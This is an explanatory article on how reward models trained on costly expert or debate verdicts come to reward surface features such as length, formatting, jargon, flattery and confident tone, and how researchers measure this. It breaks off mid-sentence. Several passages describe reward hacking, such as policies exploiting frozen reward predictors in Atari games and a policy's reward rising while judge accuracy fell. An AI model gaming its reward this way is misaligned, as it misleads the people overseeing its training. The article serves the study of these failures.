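# Reward models that learn surface correlates of expensive verdicts

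## How careful judgements are turned into a cheap reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an evaluator would judge an AI system's output. Developers use its predictions to train a language model to produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly. The practice began as a way to save human labour, and it saves the most when each judgement takes a lot of work, such as when an expert needs an hour to check one answer. The reward model predicts the expert's verdict from little more than the text of the answer. It may learn to recognise the qualities the expert was judging, such as correctness, but it may also learn features that merely accompanied good verdicts in the training data, such as length or a confident tone. A language model trained against it will then produce longer and more confident answers whether or not they are better. Most research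 on this failure concerns quick choices between two chatbot answers, and much less concerns reward models fitted to expert reviews or debates.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that receive more reward more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

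*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages of training. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good responses written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the developers optimise the policy against the reward model. Comparisons are popular because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

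The reward model is usually a language model with one part exchanged. In the common design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out with code, a small linear layer converts the network's internal representation of the whole text into a single number. The input is the prompt and the response. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

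P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the other direction, 2.7 times as strongly. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results.

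The label in this procedure is one bit that records which response won but not why, so even a reviewer's detailed written explanation has no effect on the loss. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses, so anything that differs between winner and loser could explain the win. Lambert reports that most developers also discard the strength of a preference by reducing graded ratings to chosen and rejected. Meta included preference strength in the loss for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale.

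With the reward model in hand, developers optimise the policy for the following quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The reference policy is normally the model after the first stage, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from it. Without that penalty, the policy can drift into responses that exploit the reward model's errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales. At β = 0.1, even a stray bonus of 0.1 points for a confident tone multiplies the probability of a confident response, relative to an equally good plain one, by 2.7. A stray bonus of a full point multiplies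 it by about 22,000.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training of the policy. One samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Researchers often use best-of-n to test how a reward model holds up under stronger optimization, since they can raise n as far as their computing resources allow.

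### Why verdicts have to be predicted

The idea of learning the evaluator's judgement predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. These systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the team called having a person score all of it "prohibitively expensive". Instead, people compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the team trained a network to predict their choices. The policy practised against the predicted reward while people compared pairs of clips from its practice and the team refitted the predictor to the growing set of answers. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

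By that paper's estimate, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing, so further savings on labour hardly seemed worth pursuing. But the labour cost was that low because each label took a person only three to five seconds.

Suppose an expert needs 40 minutes to compare two answers to a technical question carefully and charges $90 an hour, so each verdict costs $60. A training run that produces a million responses, compared in pairs, would need 500,000 verdicts, which would cost $30 million and take more than 160 working years. A set of 5,000 verdicts costs $300,000, and a reward model fitted to that set can score the million responses for the price of running a network. Predicting the verdicts would be the only affordable option even if the expert worked ten times faster.

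Expensive verdicts come in several kinds. In expert review, a specialist checks a response, often by consulting sources or running code. In critique-assisted review, a model called a critic first points out possible faults, and the reviewer decides which are real. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge decides which one won. In rubric grading, a person or a model checks the response against each item in a list of weighted criteria.

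Two proposals from 2018 combined this kind of assistance with a learned reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed separating learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it, partly because a user cannot comment on every action. They suggested recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. In this method, AI systems trained on simpler tasks help a person judge the next system. Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole book to produce a single reward, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters. The person's judgement is then used to train the reward model for the novel-writing system. The scheme assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks,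 evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements to win a human judge's verdict. Because people would not have time to judge every debate, they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and letting it judge most of the debates. They expected this to need less data than training the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

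The predictor in that proposal still receives the debate. Irving and colleagues would check its accuracy by showing the same debate to the predictor and to a person. They were willing to drop the debate after training, when the agent can simply state its answer. Fitting a reward model to debate verdicts and then giving it only the question and the answer is a further step, and they give no argument for it in the 2018 paper.

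### Live judges and distilled reward models

A live judge and a distilled reward model are easy to confuse because both replace a human verdict with an automatic score. A live judge evaluates each output during training, with whatever assistance the procedure provides. A distilled reward model learns from past verdicts, then scores new outputs without the procedure that produced those verdicts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller, frozen language model as a live judge. They sampled the judge eight times for every attempted solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. In the debate version, the judge's input also included a critique of the solution, written by the model in training. This requires eight judge calls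 and a critique per attempt, which is practical with a small model as judge but not with a panel of experts.

A live judge can also fail. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. Training with a critic, whose critique the judge could read, limited this decline. A distilled reward model usually isn't given a critique, the sources the reviewer opened, the reviewer's notes or, where the verdict came from a debate, the transcript.

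Suppose two answers about the dose of a drug differ in only one figure, and a reviewer looks up the dose and marks one answer as wrong. The reward model receives two nearly identical texts and a label. It can reproduce the verdict on similar pairs if its pretraining taught it the right doses, and large networks do contain a lot of such knowledge. Where that knowledge runs out, the model can use only the wording. Those are also the cases that justified paying for a reviewer, since a verdict that anyone could reach by reading the answer would not need an expert.

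Keeping the transcript or the notes in the reward model's input would partly fix this. But every new response would then need its own debate or set of notes before the model could score it, so using the model would save much less work.

### Optimising against an imperfect predictor

The early papers contain examples of policies exploiting a learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start and did not update the reward predictor afterwards, a policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from another Atari game in which the score from a frozen reward model rose while the true game score collapsed.

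Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect behind such anecdotes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on them. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

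Each verdict costs $60, so it matters how much additional verdicts would help. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Intuitively, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. The paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on M. Taken at face value, the law implies that increasing the number of verdicts from 5,000 to 50,000 raises the attainable gain by about 13%.

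In one respect, both sets of experiments gave the proxy an easier task than learning from expert verdicts. The gold model judged from the same text that the proxy received, so no label depended on a source or an argument that the proxy lacked. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

The remedy in the 2017 work was to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour, so that each new exploit soon appeared in the labelled examples. This cost almost nothing because each clip took only a few seconds to judge. In the invented example above, 1,000 new verdicts would cost $60,000 and take one expert about four months, by which time the policy's behaviour would have changed.

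## What makes a feature a surface correlate, and how reliance on it is measured

A feature is a surface correlate if it predicts the verdict in the training data but changing it alone would not change a careful evaluator's verdict. Counting is enough to check the first condition, but the second requires an experiment in which a careful evaluator judges both a response and a rewritten version that differs only in that feature.

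*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The longer answer uses bold text and attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone", while the shorter one is plain and correct. FsfairX, a widely used open reward model, scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468, which implies a 50.4% chance that an annotator would choose the false answer.

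The answers in this pair differ in facts, length and layout, so comparing them does not show that the formatting caused the mistake. One can test this by removing the bold text from the false answer and scoring it again. If the score falls, the reward model relies on bold text. If a careful evaluator judges the answer the same without it, bold text is a surface correlate. The failure occurs when a feature affects the reward model's score but not the careful verdict.

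### A statistical version of the definition

Lamparth and colleagues define a similar idea without any rewriting. They start from a set of measurable features and a true reward R, the quality that the reward model is supposed to predict. A feature is spurious if

E[R | prompt, all the other features] does not depend on the feature

The average is over the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used to test the reward model. A feature that fails this condition is "structurally relevant".

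Whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious depends on which other features are in the set. Suppose 40 of 50 long answers and 20 of 50 short answers are correct, and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If length is the only feature in the set, it counts as relevant, because the average true reward is 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. If the set also includes correctness, length becomes spurious, because answers that are equally correct earn the same reward at either length. The counterfactual test classifies length as spurious in both cases, because padding a wrong answer does not make it correct.

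Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal idea as basic and the statistical condition as its observable counterpart. The two agree only under strong assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the reward. That assumption is hard to meet when verdicts are expensive, because a set of cheaply measured features will usually leave out correctness, which the reviewer was paid to establish.

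The statistical definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay the same. Exclamation marks, bullet points and headers are hard to separate from length, because a very short answer has room for only a few of them. Flattery is easier to separate, since an answer of almost any length can include it or leave it out.

### Features that carry some information

Substance means the properties the evaluator was asked to judge, so a feature can be a surface correlate under one instruction and not under another. For example, two answers might give the same steps for installing a program, one in a paragraph and the other in a numbered list. The numbering should make no difference if the reviewer is judging only whether the steps are correct, but it may matter if the reviewer is judging which answer is more useful, because it makes the steps easier to follow.

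Whether jargon improves a response depends on the reader. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure to include the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Most people who ask about the benefits of exercise would find this worse, but a physiologist might find the technical term more precise. A reward model that gives jargon a bonus on every prompt will therefore misjudge what most readers prefer, and a test for this bias has to hold the reader fixed as well as the substance.

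The effect of a confident tone on a rating can change sign depending on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a reviewer judges how far a reader can rely on an answer. The reviewer rates a confident correct answer one point above a hedged correct one, and a confident wrong answer one point below a hedged wrong one. If 80% of the answers are correct, a confident tone raises the rating by 0.6 points on average. A reward model that cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones could add 0.6 points for confidence everywhere. This would match the average effect, but it would also reward confidence in wrong answers, where it does the most damage.

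Length is the most common case of a feature that is partly informative. Take three answers to a question about a drug:

- Answer A gives the correct dose.
- Answer B gives the dose and adds 30 words about a dangerous interaction with another drug.
- Answer C gives the dose and adds 30 words that repeat it.

A careful reviewer would put B first and rate A and C about equally, or C slightly lower for wasting the reader's time. A reward model that cannot detect drug interactions but gives a bonus for length ranks B and C together above A, which is correct for B but not for C. Removing the length bonus makes the model score all three the same, which corrects the mistake about C but loses the correct preference for B. To get both right, the model would have to detect the interaction, and removing the bonus does not give it that ability.

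There is evidence of this harm in ordinary preference data. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Bu and others that tested two ways of removing the effect of length on reward. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other gave length a separate output in the reward model. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

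### Noise, evaluator bias and overoptimisation

Random label noise is a different problem. Suppose careful annotators would choose A over B 90% of the time, but 10% of recorded choices are flipped by accident. A then wins 82% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two scores, but the flips do not favour long or confident answers, and a larger dataset averages them out.

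A reward model can learn to rely on a surface correlate even if every label is correct. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, say this happens when two causes combine: training data in which surface cues predict which answer wins, and a learning process that settles on those cues. More labels of the same kind will not help as long as the cue keeps accompanying the better answer.

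Disagreement between experts can be systematic rather than random. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging more ratings from the same three people would not have shown which framework was right.

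An evaluator can also have a real preference for the feature. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model that scores the longer one higher has predicted their choices correctly. The remedy is then to change the instructions or the evaluators, since a better predictor would reproduce the preference more accurately. Showing the evaluator the same rewritten pair as the reward model helps to distinguish the two problems. If only the reward model scores the longer version higher, it has added the bias. If the evaluator also prefers that version, the bias was probably in the labels, although a hurried annotator may favour a version they would not favour after a close reading.

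Overoptimisation, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, begins only after optimisation against a mostly sound reward model has brought some real improvement. Reliance on a surface correlate exists before any policy has been trained, and scoring two texts can reveal it. Optimisation makes that reliance more harmful, but it can also exploit errors unrelated to surface correlates. For example, an odd string of characters might score very highly even though it never accompanied a good verdict in the training data.

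### Why raw correlation misleads

Researchers developed the following measures on reward models fitted to ordinary preference data, and in some cases on live AI judges. None requires a particular kind of label, so one could apply them to a reward model distilled from expert reviews or debates.

The simplest measure is the correlation between a feature and the score. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one:

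| Question | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 1.0 |
| Easy | 60 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 300 | 3.0 |
| Hard | 340 | 2.8 |

The shorter answer to each question scores higher, even though the correlation between length and score across all four answers is 0.98. The correlation comes from the difference between the questions, not from a bias towards long answers. A policy cannot exploit that difference because it does not choose which question it gets.

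Lamparth and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They generated 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and scored them with five reward models. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value across all the answers pooled together, but only 0.10 within each prompt. For one model, the within-prompt correlation was slightly negative. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one.

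Comparing answers to the same prompt still does not isolate the effect of a feature such as length. Longer answers may also contain more facts, more headings and fewer spelling mistakes, and any of these could raise the score.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a reward model's reliance on a feature as an average treatment effect, a term from causal inference. It is the average change in the score when one adds the feature to a response and keeps everything else the same:

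effect = average of [R(prompt, response with the feature) − R(prompt, same response without it)]

Datasets almost never contain pairs of texts that differ only in the feature being tested, so Reber and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write them. But language models change more than they are asked to. When GPT-4o rewrote film reviews, it nearly always corrected the spelling too, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the combined effect of the feature and the spelling.

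Their solution is to rewrite the text twice, first to remove the feature and then to put it back. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score. Both rewrites have clean spelling because they have been through the language model, so the effect of spelling cancels out.

They tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, so that the feature and the typos went together. Two of their examples received the following scores:

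| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which would mean that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the true effect of zero. In the full experiment, the first two estimates moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

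They prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature. The first assumption is plausible for spelling, but less so for length. A language model may invent details when it lengthens an answer and drop details when it shortens one, so the unwanted changes can differ by direction and need not cancel.

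Removing a feature can also have a different effect from adding it. For example, shortening a long answer may lower its score by more than lengthening a short one raises it. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately before combining them. When they applied this method to leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison of averages gave. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

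RATE measures how the reward model responds to a feature, whether or not it should. For example, it can measure the effect of helpfulness, where a large effect is desirable. Showing that a reward model is wrong also requires an evaluator's verdict on the same pairs.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such verdicts. They used double rewriting to produce pairs that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair and a majority vote. Write Δs for the reward model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher:

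skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs > 0]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree:

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − 1[people prefer the version with more of the feature] |

If people prefer the numbered list in 80% of pairs, a good reward model should also have a skew of about 80%, rather than 50%. Comparing the two skews roughly separates a bias that the reward model added from a preference that people share.

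Suppose we test jargon with ten pairs. The reward model scores the jargon version higher in seven of them, a skew of 70%, and people prefer it in four, a skew of 40%. If those four are all among the model's seven, the model and people disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If only one of the four is among the seven, they disagree on nine pairs, and miscalibration is 90%. Miscalibration cannot be smaller than the gap between the skews, but it can be much larger, so one needs both the skews and the miscalibration.

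Ties cause a problem for the second formula. Participants could answer that neither version was better, but the formula records a 0 unless a majority preferred the version with more of the feature. If the feature is a true surface correlate, a careful evaluator should report a tie. If every pair were a tie, a reward model whose scores differed only by tiny random amounts would have a miscalibration rate of about 50%. Both rates also ignore the size of the difference in scores, which matters a great deal to a policy in training. RATE measures that size, so the two methods work well together.

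The pairs do not isolate surface features perfectly. In one sample pair for length, the plain version says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise might be jogging for at least 30 minutes a day, which is new information. Vagueness fits the definition of a surface correlate even less well, because replacing specific claims with general ones removes substance. A careful verdict should change in that case, but the reward model's score changes in the wrong direction.

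The human verdicts were also quick. For four of the five features, they came from online participants in studies meant to take three or four minutes. These verdicts show what ordinary readers prefer, which may differ from what an expert would conclude after checking. Repeating the comparisons with three experts per pair, at $60 per verdict, would cost $18,000 for each feature.

### Setting style against correctness

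Another approach starts from answers whose correctness is already known and varies the style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *RM-Bench*, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the same language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so the reward model could not succeed by recognising the style of a stronger writer. For chat, they had the model insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and used automatic checks to find a correct and an incorrect one.

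One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding the clause "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", which doesn't correct the error, then raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

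Every answer in the benchmark comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for correctness, nothing for the concise style, 0.4 for detail and 0.8 for detail with formatting. The correct answer then leads by the following margins:

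| Style of correct answer | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Detailed | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Formatted | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

The Easy score is the accuracy on the three comparisons below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style. The Normal score covers the diagonal, where the styles match, and the Hard score covers the three comparisons above it, where the incorrect answer has the richer style. This reward model gets 100% on Easy and Normal and 67% on Hard. If its bonus for correctness were only 0.3, its Hard score would fall to 0% and the other two would not change. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three, so the gap between Easy and Hard measures a model's reliance on style.

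The benchmark holds substance fixed only approximately. Liu, Yao and colleagues made the concise versions by having a language model summarise the detailed ones. In the chat section, this reduced the correct answers from an average of 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 40. A summary that short leaves out useful detail and could even leave out the inserted error. Comparing the two detailed styles holds substance fixed more closely, because the language model only had to remove the formatting from one to make the other.

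The three scores are most useful together, as an experiment by Shinoda and colleagues shows. They applied an existing length correction to FsfairX. The correction estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it, which assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. The Hard score rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but the Easy score fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and the overall average stayed at 71.3%.

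A model that had only stopped relying on length would score similarly on Easy and Hard. The corrected model did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so it had acquired a bias against long or formatted answers. This is probably because longer answers in the data used to fit the correction tended to be better, so the correction subtracted some of the reward for quality along with the reward for length.

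## Why training on verdicts favours the correlate

The usual explanation for a reward model's reliance on style combines four claims:

- A verdict carries little information about the reasons behind it.
- The correlate predicts the verdict in the training data.
- The correlate is easier to compute than the substance, or the input lacks the evidence that decided the verdict.
- Training rewards agreement with the verdict, however the model reaches it.

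An objection to each claim limits where the argument applies. The evidence comes from theory, artificial tasks and ordinary preference data. None of the experiments below used a reward model distilled from expert reviews or debates.

### A verdict carries little information about its grounds

Each label is a single bit, so the 5,000 expert verdicts in the earlier example contain at most 625 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, and they don't include the reviewers' reasons.

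One can object that information accumulates across verdicts. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 hypotheses, and a pretrained network that already has a concept of correctness only has to learn that the reviewers wanted it. If the better answer is the shorter one in 40% of pairs, a few hundred labels should show that correctness predicts the verdict better than length does.

This is right as long as the model can detect correctness in those pairs. But labels cannot distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions on every training pair. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and others, who found this problem, known as underspecification, in many areas of machine learning. Models that performed equally well in training behaved differently once deployed.

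### The correlate predicts the verdict in the data

A feature can predict the verdict because evaluators like it or because it accompanies better answers. For example, a more capable model may write answers that are longer and more often correct, and an answer that covers more cases needs more words. In open preference datasets, the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite.

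Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether a reward model would ignore a cue this weak and whether a developer could filter it out. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example containing the format under test. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 pairs of the same kind for each format. A model that ignored the format would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

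| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500 pairs. The same share of 5,000 expert verdicts would be 35, although the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number matters.

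The added pairs were unusually strong evidence for the format, since the winning and losing answers differed in nothing else and no remaining pair favoured the answer without it. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model learns a cue that nothing contradicts, but not that 500 pairs favouring the format would outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in which the plainer answer won.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that filtering is not enough, partly because the model trained without any bold text still preferred it 57.5% of the time. That evidence is thin, because with 200 test pairs 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50%, and the figure was 49.0% in a later experiment where they deleted all pairs with bold text or lists.

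The amount of data lost is a better argument against filtering. Filtering removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Deleting the same share of the 5,000 expert verdicts would discard verdicts that cost $171,000.

Their alternative was to give the reward model a second output that absorbs the effect of format. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, while accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%. But the method needs a count of each format, so it works only for features the developer has thought of. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly criticises many existing remedies for requiring shortcuts to be defined in advance.

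### The correlate is easier to learn, or the evidence is missing

Deep networks often solve a task through superficial regularities, which is called shortcut learning. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which networks relied on easy linear features over harder nonlinear ones, even when the harder features predicted the label better. Some researchers attribute this to the architecture or the training algorithm, while others found the same bias toward simple functions in untrained networks with random weights. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer network on simple artificial data and finds that ordinary training fails to learn the features that matter.

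The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies this idea to reward models. It argues that when training compresses quality into a single number, the link between length and quality survives because it is easier to represent than something like conciseness. This is plausible, but the evidence that substance is harder to learn is weaker than the survey's wording suggests. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) builds a theory on the same idea, stated as an assumption that shortcuts take far fewer samples to learn than causal reasoning does.

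That paper also measures difficulty from a random starting point, whereas a pretrained network may already detect a wrong drug dose as easily as a long answer. Whether the correlate is easier therefore depends on the feature and the base model, and would have to be tested case by case.

The argument is stronger when the decisive evidence is missing from the input, because no amount of model capacity can recover it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies this problem as "hidden context", which is information that affected the feedback but that the preference model doesn't receive. Examples include a source the reviewer looked up and a debate transcript the reward model never sees. The paper proves that standard preference learning ranks alternatives by Borda count, which is the average probability that an alternative beats the others.

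Suppose answers that give a precise figure without a source beat the alternatives 70% of the time, because the figure is usually right. A reward model that cannot check figures will give all such answers the same score, reflecting that 70%, whether the figure is right or wrong.

### Training rewards any route to the verdict

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes verbosity, flattery and tone as shortcuts that a reward model can use to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss.

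A forecaster who knew only the lengths of two answers, and that the longer one usually won, should predict that the longer one will win. A reward model that favours the longer answer for the same reason is making the best prediction it can, and the training procedure has worked as designed.

The problem arises when a policy is trained to maximise the reward model's prediction. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* separates two quantities that cannot be distinguished from observational data alone. For length, these are the probability that an answer is good given that it is long, and the probability that it would be good if someone made it long. A reward model learns the first from past verdicts, but training a policy requires the second, because the policy can add length without adding anything else.

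### A worked example

Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs. In half of the pairs, the reward model can assess the substance and always identifies the better answer. In the other half, it can compare only the lengths. The 60% figure holds in both halves.

If the model ignores length, it gets all of the visible half right and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 50% + 25% = 75%. If it picks the longer answer whenever it cannot see the substance, its accuracy is 50% + 30% = 80%. Training will therefore favour using length even though every label is correct.

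The size of the bonus follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the unseen pairs, the loss is lowest when the score difference equals the log-odds that the longer answer wins. With a perfect reviewer, that difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

If the reviewer errs at random in 20% of pairs, the longer answer wins when it is better and the reviewer is right, or when it is worse and the reviewer is wrong. This happens in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, so the weight on length falls to ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Removing the random errors would raise the weight back to 0.41 and make the model rely more on length.

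If the same 20% of errors instead all favour the longer answer, that answer wins 80% of the time and the weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. For each weight, the last column below gives the factor by which ideal optimisation at β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of a longer answer, relative to an equally good shorter one, when the reward model cannot detect the substance.

| Reviewer | Longer answer wins | Weight on length | Effect on the policy |
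|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 0.41 | × 58 |
| 20% random errors | 56% | 0.24 | × 11 |
| 20% errors, all favouring length | 80% | 1.39 | × 1 million |

Biased errors also distort what the model learns from pairs where it can detect the difference in substance. When the shorter answer is better, this reviewer still chooses the longer one half the time, so even a model that detects substance perfectly will learn to give the two answers equal scores. Perfect labels fix this completely, but they only reduce the weight in the unseen pairs from 1.39 to 0.41. The remaining weight comes from a correlation among the responses themselves, which better labels cannot remove.

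The example assumes unlimited data, which matters for the claim about random errors. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) is consistent with the direction of that claim, since its method adds random label errors to weaken the link between a biasing feature and the label. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) find the opposite for finite samples, with label noise increasing reliance on spurious correlations.

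Both could be true. With few labels, random errors may prevent the model from learning to recognise the substance at all. If errors reduced the share of pairs in which it recognises the substance from 50% to 30%, length would have a smaller weight but would decide 70% of pairs instead of 50%. Neither paper studied reward models, so it is unclear which effect would be larger with a few thousand expert verdicts.

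### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified setting, the score is a weighted sum of features, so DPO amounts to the same logistic regression as fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model. Some features are causal, meaning they determine quality, and the others are surface correlates, which the paper calls spurious.

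For each pair, take every feature's value in the winner minus its value in the loser. Let μ be the average of these differences and Σ the matrix of their average products. When score differences are small, the weights w that training settles on satisfy

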